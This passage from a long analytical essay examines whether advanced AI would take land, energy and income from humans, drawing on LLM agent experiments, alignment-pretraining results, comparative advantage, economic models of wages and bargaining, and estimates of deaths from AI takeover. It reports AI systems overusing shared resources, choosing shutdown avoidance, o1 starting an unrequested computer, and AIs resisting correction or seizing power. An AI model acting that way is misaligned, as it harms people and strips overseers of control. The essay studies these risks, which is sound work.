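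Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, and the model does keep taking more of something long after it has enough. But an optimiser should improve its score, and these runs made the score much worse. The series 15, 20, 25, 30 suggests that the model may instead have been continuing a pattern, since it was trained to continue text and its prompt included all its past actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider this explanation and others, such as a habit of maximising when in doubt, and do not claim to know which is right. Hiding the past actions, which the model does not strictly need for the tasks, would be a simple way to test the pattern explanation.

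Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate kinds of failure and report no overall failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common such runs were. The scores were only text in the prompt and were not used to train the model, so the results provide little evidence about an AI whose training gave it a limited goal. They do show that describing a limited goal to a model may not be enough to make it act on that goal for long. In many trials the failures took dozens of steps to appear, so a short test would have missed them. An AI's overuse of a shared resource affects the other people who use it in much the same way whether the cause is a drive or a bad habit.

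### What models learn from stories about AI

If models imitate the text they are trained on, changing that text should change their choices. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on such text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, stories and research papers. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

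Tice and colleagues then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The bad option was a step that instrumental convergence predicts, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI in training | Bad option, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Bad option, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
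| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the invented documents did not cover and lasted through the further training that makes a model into a helpful assistant. After that training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The bad examples had a weaker effect, which did not carry over to other scenarios. After the further training, the model trained on them even did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

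These percentages cover deception, flattery and other topics as well as resources, so they do not measure how much the choice to acquire resources changed. Choosing between two written options is much easier than running a power grid for a month. And because each model was expensive to train, Tice and colleagues could not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary by chance. Still, this is the best evidence here that training text causes such choices, because the experimenters controlled that text.

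Training text can also affect which resources a model would use. *Bioalignment* (2026) found that language models tend to favour synthetic over biological approaches to problems in energy, materials and manufacturing. Further training on as little as half a million tokens of text shifted two small models towards biological approaches.

### Imitation, tasks and drives

The results are evidence against models having a fixed urge to survive or gather resources that is strong enough to override the prompt, because a sentence about duty or games changed their choices so much. Models could still have a weaker or less consistent drive that, like the trillionth-per-dollar term, might matter only when the stakes were very large.

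It is much harder to tell imitation from pursuit of a task. The sentence about a game may have led GPT-4o to imitate a different kind of story or to think it had a different task, and either would change its behaviour. The clearest case of task pursuit is still o1's search for the hidden text, because the extra computer it started without being asked had an obvious use in the task.

A behavior learned by imitation can also become a drive. A person may pick up a habit by copying others and keep it for life. Likewise, a model could learn from stories that AI systems gather resources, and then do so in every setting. We therefore can't judge how stable a tendency is from its origin alone.

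A better test for a drive would be to give an agent a small task, make far more energy available than the task needed, and see whether the agent collected the surplus. Experimenters would repeat the test with different wording, over long runs, and without showing the agent its past actions. They would also have to make sure that the surplus could not improve the agent's chance of success, since that was why the capped pump-maker took everything.

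None of these simulations included a person or an agent representing one. Their agents were also roughly equal in power, whereas the argument from scarcity concerns an AI that can take what it wants. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates a case closer to this, in which one agent has the right to take everything left in a shared pool. But an AI that would take fish from another AI might not take food from a person, since companies train their models not to harm people and give them much less guidance about harming simulated fishermen.

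## Whether trade would protect human needs

An AI trained not to harm people might never take anyone's food but still leave them hungry by outbidding them for farmland. How much people could bid would depend on their earnings and assets. Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to keep earning, however good machines become.

### Comparative advantage

A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than anyone else does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't think this principle will save humanity, explains it with two imaginary countries. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia is faster at making both:

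| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, without trade | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, while Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

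This works however large the productivity gap is. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, the same swap would still save Sylvania five hours, though Freedonia would save only 3.6 seconds.

### Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this reasoning to machines that are better than people at everything. He argues that people could keep well-paid jobs because AI needs computing power, which is limited at any moment, while human brains and muscles do not.

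Suppose an AI using a gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but every hour it spends with patients costs $2,000 of engineering, so it makes more sense for the human to see the patients.

The doctor's pay in this example also depends on how much the computing power needed to replace her could earn elsewhere. AI needs a fifth of a gigaflop to match her work hour for hour. Suppose companies built so much computing power that all the $2,000 engineering jobs were taken, and the next gigaflop could earn only $500 an hour elsewhere. AI would move into medicine until a gigaflop earned only $500 an hour there too, and an hour of the doctor's work would be worth a fifth of that, or about $100.

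Smith replies that computing power would not lose its value in this way. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. People in such a society might happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

Smith makes an exception for energy, because people need it too. If companies could make more computing power just by using more energy, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. He gives two precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

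Smith doubts that AI would go so far, partly because governments would intervene and partly because chips are hard to make. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that energy is not the main bottleneck. But if a factory costs twice as much and its chips do four times the work, computing still gets cheaper. Present shortages are better evidence, though mixed. Of the bottlenecks the IEA lists, fast memory and chip packaging limit only computing, while gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines also supply homes with electricity.

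Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later and wrote that the real economic danger was AI using up the land and energy that people need. He called for laws to limit how much land and energy data centres could take.

### What the theorem leaves out

Comparative advantage shows that parties do better by trading than by not trading, if they would survive and keep their land either way. Suppose Freedonia saves one hour of work by trading for Sylvania's hot dogs. If it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky makes this point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

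He also compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is about the same fraction. Arnault would give $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at more than $77 and had no cheaper way to get one. Likewise, people could get Earth's sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make itself with the same light.

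Even if nobody seizes anything, wages may be too low to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of their current wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world of strong AI. Yudkowsky says one such assumption is that everyone's labour continues to exist. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that comparative advantage means humans add something, but what they add must also be worth more than the share of resources they need.

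### A worker and a field

Suppose a computer drawing 50 W can do a person's work. Feeding that person takes 0.2 hectares of land, which could instead yield 20 kW of solar power, enough to run 400 such computers. If energy were the only scarce resource, the land would be worth 400 times as much as the person's work.

Both land figures are reasonable. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares each, not counting pasture. A very plain diet would need less, because a body that runs on 100 W uses the energy in about 225 kilograms of wheat a year, which would take about 0.06 hectares to grow at a yield of 4 tonnes per hectare.

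The solar figure works out to 10 W per square metre. Panels that are 20% efficient and cover half the ground would produce that much where sunlight averages 100 W per square metre, as in cloudy parts of northern Europe. At the 40 W per square metre assumed earlier for a sunny place, the same land would yield 80 kW.

The 50 W figure is only an assumption. If replacing a person took a 1,000 W processor running constantly, the land would be worth 20 times as much as the person's work. The work would be worth more than the land only if replacing the person took over 20 kW.

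The cost of equipment makes an even bigger difference. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the computer uses $22 of electricity a year, and the solar farm sells $8,760 worth. If panels, wiring and interest take nine tenths of that revenue, the land earns $876. If electricity is only a tenth of the cost of computing, replacing the person costs $219 a year, so the land earns four times the value of the person's work. The ratio is 400 only when chips and panels cost almost nothing, which is close to Smith's exception.

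If solar farms were built in deserts or orbit, they might not compete with crops for land. Land could stay cheap, but people would still have to earn enough to eat. At $220 a tonne, a year's wheat for one person costs about $50. Someone who earned $219 a year could buy it and have $169 left for everything else, but someone who earned $22 could not afford the wheat.

Growing food indoors would need less land but more power. If 1% of the electricity used by the lamps ended up as energy in food, feeding one person would take 10 kW, 200 times what the computer uses. Even a process that turned electricity into food without loss would need 100 W per person, twice what the computer uses.

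### What economists' models predict

In this example, nobody would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a similar result for a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that total computing power will grow without limit. The amount of work of type ω that gets done is

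X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω)

L is human labour, Q is the computing power used, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. He finds that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because the supply of human labour is fixed and any bottleneck left to people alone would hold back growth. Comparative advantage therefore wouldn't reserve any bottleneck work for people alone.

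The wage for a skill then approaches

W = A × CEU

CEU is the computing power needed to replace a worker with a given skill at the most computing-intensive task they do. A is the extra output from one more unit of computing power. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

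In the basic model, A settles at a constant value, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing. This contradicts Smith's claim that the value of AI's time would rise without limit. But in another version of Restrepo's model, AI does scientific research and keeps improving technology. The equations there imply that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output, so Smith's optimism depends partly on continued scientific progress.

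In both versions, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for brains, 8 billion people would provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation.

A tiny share of a huge economy could still be a good income. Restrepo proves that in the basic model total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. Some groups could still earn less. When the pace of automation depends on advances in algorithms, pay for a skill drops suddenly once AI can do the last task that requires it.

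Restrepo acknowledges that this proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Farmers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land.

To see what difference land makes, suppose a region's grain harvest in tonnes is

√(hectares × workers)

With 100 workers on 100 hectares, the harvest is 100 tonnes. In a competitive market, half goes to labour and half to landowners. Then machines arrive that do the work of another 9,900 people and take up no land:

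| | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 100 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Pay per worker | 0.5 tonnes | 0.05 tonnes |
| Rent per hectare | 0.5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |

A person who needs 0.225 tonnes of grain a year could live on the old wage but not on the new one, even though there is ten times as much grain.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation, Matthew Barnett similarly argued that AI could expand the supply of labour faster than other inputs could grow, and so drive wages below subsistence. Better technology would push wages up again, but in this example harvests would have to improve tenfold to restore the old wage.

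Economic models usually treat people as agents and machines as their property. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats them alike. Both use output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply labour. What they use adds up to total output:

Xʰ + Xᵐ = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Xʰ and Xᵐ are the amounts that humans and machines use, L is labour, A is its productivity, and T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy.

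In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019), the size of each population depends on its income. In one example, the human population shrinks when income falls below subsistence. If people earned 80% of what they needed, a population that would otherwise grow by 1% per period would shrink by 19%.

Korinek finds that machines compete with people for resources but can support people if they are productive enough. A machine that uses 10 units of output and adds 5 leaves people with 5 fewer, but one that uses 10 and adds 15 leaves 5 more to share. Greater productivity therefore doesn't have to hurt people, contrary to the simplest argument from scarcity. But people benefit only if the surplus goes to them, which depends on what each side owns at the start, how fast it accumulates more, and whether it can take resources by trickery or force. Korinek concludes that an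 economy made up only of machines is possible.

He estimates that machines used 18% of American GDP in 2018. This counts all investment as use by machines, and he says it is a severe underestimate. But investment includes houses, so the figure is only a rough guide.

According to the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered two possible futures, one in which rich people enhance their own intelligence and another in which autonomous machines separate themselves from humanity. In both, most people eventually fall below subsistence unless governments act.

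### The comparison with horses

Mohseni notes that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Korinek quotes a 1983 prediction by the economist Wassily Leontief that human labour would decline in the same way. Horses could still pull carts, and Smith says their food became cheaper. But they also needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and that land and labour had more profitable uses.

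The case of horses shows that workers can keep a comparative advantage and still not be worth their upkeep. But horses couldn't own property, buy food or vote, and their owners decided whether they bred.

People who own land can end up better off even if their wages fall. In the grain example, a worker who owned one hectare received 1 tonne a year before the machines came and 5.05 tonnes afterwards, even though her wage fell by nine tenths. Restrepo argues similarly in a footnote that even if land and other resources are limited, total income from labour and these resources rises, so AI cannot make people collectively worse off as long as people own the resources.

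The word "collectively" matters because a worker with no land would get only 0.05 tonnes and would be in much the same position as the horse. Smith's examples from Colorado and India are therefore closer comparisons than horses, since they involve people who went short while water and land went on the market to buyers who could pay more.

### Living on property

Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson expects people to be able to live on retirement income from what they own, provided there is a law that all parties accept. This could protect only people who own something. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything.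 Income would be far more unequal if it came mainly from capital instead of wages.

People would also need income from capital. In Growiec and colleagues' model, physical capital does the work, and either humans or AI direct it. Once AI can do every essential task, the scarcest input is hardware such as chips and robots, and its share of income rises towards 100%. They conclude that the best ways to spread income would be to give everyone a share of capital, or to pay a basic income funded by taxes on capital and rising with its returns. A tax on wages would raise less and less as labour's share of income shrank.

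Their model doesn't include a fixed supply of land, and in the grain example landowners gained most. Which assets would protect people depends on what turns out to be scarcest. Nobody knows this in advance, so owning a mixture of assets would be safer.

Even people who own the right assets could fall behind AI systems that save more. Suppose people and AI systems each start with half of all capital, which earns 10% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend half their income. After 50 years, people have about 11 times as much capital as they started with, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 9%. If land prices have risen in line with total capital, people can afford less than a fifth of the land they could at the start. Korinek lists greater patience as one way machines could gain resources under existing property rights.

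Growiec and colleagues limit their conclusion to a world where AI is aligned with humans. If an autonomous AI kept the income from capital, people would lose it, just as if foreigners owned the capital. In their model, people's income from capital after tax is

(1 − τ) × (1 − ζ) × r × K

Suppose a country's capital earns 1,000 units. If its own people own all of the capital, a 30% tax on those earnings raises 300 units for a basic income. If foreigners or autonomous AI systems own 95% of it, the same tax on the people's share raises only 15 units. To raise the full 300, the government would also have to tax the share owned by AI systems, which might be able to refuse.

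Smith also worries that AI might one day demand to own itself and the equipment it runs on, since his argument assumes that its profits go to humans. Laws could forbid this, but someone would have to enforce them. Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI, whose care for humans would then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. (Giving AI systems legal rights might give them more reason to respect human property, but only while they gain from dealing with people.)

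### Reserving land and energy

An income protects people only if it keeps up with prices. Governments could instead reserve some resources for people directly. Korinek's options include a regular subsistence income and a "human reservation", in which people receive restricted property rights. The restrictions could include a ban on selling the land for other uses. Without such a ban, a poor family might sell its field to a data-centre company for what seemed a large sum, and later be unable to afford food.

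If each person needs 0.2 hectares to grow food, 8 billion people would need 16 million square kilometres, about 11% of the world's land. This is roughly the area of all cropland in use today, so machines could use most of the planet's deserts without reducing the food supply.

Smith's proposed limits on data centres would leave land and energy for people. They would also keep computing power scarce, and Smith argues that this scarcity makes human work worth paying for. People would go without whatever the extra AI could have produced, such as new medicines. A limit in one country might also mainly move data centres to another.

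To protect the climate, governments would have to limit heat and pollution as well as reserve land, because enough waste heat from machines elsewhere would warm the reserved fields too.

They would also need the power to enforce these rules against whoever owned the machines. Smith thinks it unlikely that a few AI owners with armies of robots would overthrow governments and let most people starve. He bases this on how human societies have behaved, which is much weaker evidence of what an AI that owned itself would do.

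## How much an AI would have to care about humans

If nobody could enforce laws against an AI, people would depend on how it chose to treat them. The philosopher David Hume considers a similar case in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. Hume thinks that people would owe these creatures kindness but not justice, and that the creatures would have no rights or property except what people chose to allow them.

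Hume saw justice as a set of rules that people keep because the rules are useful. He argued that nobody would need property if nature gave everyone more than enough, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. Property rules are useful when goods are moderately scarce, people care about others only to a limited degree, and each side can make the other regret breaking the rules. Advanced AI might leave people unable to make it regret breaking them. Hume also knew that kindness can fail. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans as creatures too weak to make them regret mistreatment, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

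Mohseni uses a mathematical model of bargaining to ask how much kindness people would need from AI, a question Hume did not ask about the creatures.

### What bargaining guarantees

In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Call it 100 units. If humans get a share *x*, their welfare is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where *s* measures how much good they can get out of resources. Welfare rises quickly with the first units and then levels off towards 1. Before AI, humans have all 100 units and *s* is 1, so their welfare is 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI then improves technology, which raises *s*. If *s* is 10, humans can reach 0.63 with only 10 units.

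The AI may need human workers and institutions to pursue its own goal. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without them. When θ is 0.8, an AI with all 100 units and no human help achieves as much as an AI with 80 units and human help. An AI that doesn't care about humans would therefore give up at most 20 units for their help. Humans need 10, so both sides can gain from a deal. When θ is 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5 units, so no deal it would accept could restore the baseline.

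The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it could achieve with the whole stock. Capability does not affect this result. An AI a thousand times as capable would still give up at most 20 units, because it would achieve a thousand times as much both with human help and without it. The deal ends when the AI no longer needs human help. Mohseni gives an example from biology. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, which release energy from food, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

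Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each party only its *disagreement point*, which is what it would have if the talks failed. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $1,000 a week until a supermarket opens next door. She would now earn $400 on her own, so she accepts a job at the supermarket for $500. Both sides gain from the deal, but she has lost half her original income. An AI could similarly lower humans' disagreement point without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy.

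The same thing can happen in the model when the AI depends on humans completely. Suppose failed talks would halve humans' baseline welfare to 0.32, and they need only 5 units to keep working. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer them 5 units, which gives them a welfare of 0.39. This is better than they would get by refusing, but worse than if AI had never existed.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. When the AI didn't care about humans, a deal that left both sides better off than they would be without each other was possible in 62% of cases, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the gap. (The percentages depend on the range of settings and are not probabilities.)

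### The care an independent AI would need

A fully independent AI gains nothing from human work, so if it doesn't care about humans it will want all 100 units. The model represents care by a weight α between 0 and 1. The AI maximises

(1 − α) × (goal output) + α × u_H(x)

At α = 0 it cares only about its own goal, and at α = 1 it cares only about human welfare.

Suppose this AI also has all the bargaining power. Raising the human share slightly costs it (1 − α)κ for each unit of *x* and gains it α × u_H′(x), where u_H′(x) is the rate at which welfare rises as humans get more. This rate falls as their share grows, and the AI stops giving when the gain no longer covers the cost. Humans therefore end up above their baseline only if the gain still exceeds the cost at x_h, the share that restores the baseline. For that, α must be greater than

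α* = κ ÷ (κ + u_H′(x_h))

With the welfare function above, x_h is 1 ÷ *s* and u_H′(x_h) is *s* ÷ e, or 3.68 when *s* is 10.

| Capability κ | Human productivity *s* | Share humans need | Care required, α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.73 |

As the AI becomes more capable, the amount it must care about humans (α) approaches 1, unless people's ability to use resources grows in step. Reducing the AI's bargaining power would not help much, because a deal that benefits both parties requires a minimum α no matter how they divide that power. When *s* is 10, this minimum is 0.61 for κ = 10 and 0.994 for κ = 1,000.

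The required values of α depend on the units of measurement. The AI adds its own output, which might be a number of paperclips, to human welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. If the welfare scale ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, the same AI would need an α of 0.21 rather than 0.996 to behave identically. A figure of 0.996 therefore doesn't mean that an AI must be "99.6% aligned". The trend is more meaningful because it holds in any units. When κ rises from 10 to 1,000 and *s* stays at 10, the weight on human welfare must rise from 2.7 times the weight on the AI's own goal to 272 times, and α* approaches 1 if κ keeps rising.

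α* keeps rising only if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that extra resources keep becoming more valuable to the AI relative to what they would be worth to humans at their baseline. In settings where the AI was very independent, had most of the bargaining power and could make conflict very damaging for humans, Mohseni found a median α* of 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 when it didn't. Better technology for humans would also hold α* down, as the last row of the table shows, but a human body would still need 100 W.

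A larger stock of resources would not reduce how much the AI has to care about humans. If the stock were a million times larger, humans would need only a millionth of the share they needed before, but each percent of the stock would also be worth a million times as much to the AI. κ and *s* would therefore rise by the same factor, and α* would not change. The AI in the model compares what a watt would do for people with what it would do for its own goal, and the number of other watts doesn't affect that comparison.

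### Whether a trace of care would be enough

Other writers think an AI would need to care only very slightly about humans, because keeping them alive would take so little of its resources. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. He expects training to produce messy preferences, so he doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would have no such preference.

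Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar argument. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that had seized power might spare humans because it preferred to, or because it hoped for a reward from others, such as aliens it might meet. The essay's guesses are about 85% that the AI would have at least a slight motive of this kind and about 80% that a slight motive would be enough, which gives roughly 70% for both.

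A reader who accepted much of this reasoning still put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% in the same calculation gives 12%. The two sides agree about the resources an AI would have to give up for humans but disagree about what values it would have after training. Neither side's estimate comes from an experiment.

Slight care for humans could also fail in several ways. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, and an AI racing against others might lose too much by slowing down. An AI might also never get round to such a small priority, just as people often don't. It could boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, since keeping people alive requires giving up less than preserving the Earth. And slight care would do little for people whose deaths made it easier for the AI to seize power. Redwood Research thinks slight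 care would probably help, but taking all this into account, it still estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects humanity to survive but never to regain control. Most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources, and an AI trained on human writing might feel much the same about us. Farms mistreat animals for profit, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and so would lack that reason to mistreat them. People could live very well on what it gave them. But they would get only a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, and they could never grow into the equals of the AIs in charge.

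A reader called this balance fragile, because an AI that cared slightly less would let humans die out and one that cared slightly more would share power with them. Another pointed out that an impatient AI might use up the living world before saving anyone. Nesov accepted that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone alive today die and later use genetic data and internet archives to recreate humanity with different people.

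The AI might also care about the wrong thing. Nate Soares, who wrote *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks that making an AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In the comments on the post, he allows that an AI might well care a little about something *like* humans, but he expects it to replace them with an improved version, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Similarly, the agent in the Bit Universe valued the human region highly but still overwrote the pattern that humans cared about.

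Mohseni works out a milder case, in which the AI cares about a measure that rises only half as much as human welfare does. An AI with an α of 0.75 would then behave as if its α were 0.6. That is too low when κ and *s* are both 10, although 0.75 would have been enough.

### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that the size of the solar system would not be enough to keep humans safe from a superintelligence, contrary to what some people expect. An AI building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would have to leave a hole for sunlight to reach Earth, which would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. An AI that didn't care about anyone on Earth would close the hole, because it could do slightly more with the extra energy.

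In his comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77, likewise, being rich doesn't make Arnault want to give the money to a stranger. Giving money away at random would be unlikely to help the stranger either, because Arnault would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

Readers objected that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. That is more like a founder asking their company's new owner for a small pension. The request is more sympathetic, but the owner still has to be capable of sympathy. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care, even a small solar system would be enough, because a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth could keep every human body running.

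The reply works against anyone who relies on size alone, but not against Christiano, who claims that an AI might well care a little about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their view on that question. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book, they still call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

### A share of the budget or a price per watt

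Much of this dispute depends on what it means to care "a little". The following comparison uses these writers' figures, but none of them makes it.

Let *a* be the share of the Sun's output that an AI keeps and *h* the share that humans get, so that *a* + *h* = 1. Give human needs a weight *w* of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. One AI maximises

(1 − w) × ln a + w × ln h

and another maximises

(1 − w) × a + w × h

The AI that uses logarithms gives humans exactly the share *w*, which is about 170,000 TW, or all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI that adds up watts gives them nothing and closes the hole, because each watt is worth about two billion times more to its own goal than to its concern for humans. It would give humans everything if *w* were above one half, but nothing at any lower value.

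If the AI with a budget set aside only a trillionth of the Sun's output, humans would get 380 TW. That is about 27 times the 14 TW of final energy that humanity uses now, but only about 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Final energy excludes the heat lost in power stations. People could run a rich civilisation on 380 TW, but Earth would be frozen and they would depend on artificial light.

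Mohseni's AI behaves more like the one that adds up watts. When κ is 1,000 and *s* is 10, it gives humans nothing out of care until α reaches 0.990, and it restores their baseline only when α is above 0.996. It can still settle on a share between nothing and everything, because human welfare levels off in Mohseni's model.

Christiano's examples suggest an AI that sets aside a share of its resources for humans, since he measures what people spend on nature or religion as a fraction of what they have. Much human generosity works this way. For example, countries tend to spend more on parks as they get richer. But an AI could instead trade lives off against other things at a fixed rate. The reader who doubted that AI would care at all imagined one that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses, so 8 billion lives are worth as much as 8 million stars.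 The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to spare people, because 8 million stars is a tiny part of the universe.

By the other writers' figures, the AI would not accept the month's delay to spare people. It would lose a billionth of 4 billion galaxies, which is four galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, then at 1,000 points per star they are worth 400 trillion points, or 50,000 times as much as everyone alive. Even if the AI lost only a trillionth of its resources, the lost stars would be worth 50 times as much as the people. The same AI would leave a hole in its shell for Earth, because it would lose less than a millionth of a point by doing so.

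An AI with a satiable goal would avoid this problem, because four more galaxies would add almost nothing to its goal. An AI that followed a strict rule would also avoid it. Another reader of Soares's post suggests that AIs might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of whoever already exists, even if they would not want to create humans where none existed. A strict rule doesn't weigh human lives against resources, so it holds no matter how many stars are at stake. But it protects people only from what it forbids, and a rule against killing people may not stop an AI from buying their farmland.

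It would be hard to tell in advance which kind of care an AI had. If the AI with a budget for humans controlled a one-gigawatt data centre, it would set aside less than half a watt for them, and no test would distinguish that from setting aside nothing.

### Getting by without care

Conflict is usually expensive, so even a party that expects to win has a reason to settle. How good a settlement humans could get would depend on how much damage they could do. In Mohseni's model, an independent AI that doesn't care about humans leaves them above their baseline only if

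γ > x_h

where γ is the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. If humans need 10 of the 100 units, they must be able to threaten a tenth of everything the AI could do. If they can threaten only 2%, the AI will give up no more than 2 units to avoid a fight, and their welfare falls from 0.63 to 0.18. They might still accept, if fighting would leave them with even less.

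As the AI becomes more capable, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output. Threats to its equipment might lose their effect more slowly, because a more efficient AI would lose more output for each power station destroyed. But it would probably also be better at guarding its power stations.

An AI that doesn't need people might instead leave them alone. Mohseni attributes this argument to Matthew Barnett (2024), who holds that such an AI has less reason to harm humans, and that satisfying people who care only about consumption would take few resources. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their baseline if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. An AI with an insatiable goal could never get all it wanted that way. Barnett's argument is therefore another reason to want AIs to have satiable goals, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI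 with an insatiable goal would leave humans alone.

People may also want more than consumption. They may want to be able to correct an AI that goes wrong, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist. Mohseni finds that even if the goal is limited, an AI with all the bargaining power leaves such people above their baseline only if

α ≥ ρg ÷ (ρg + c)

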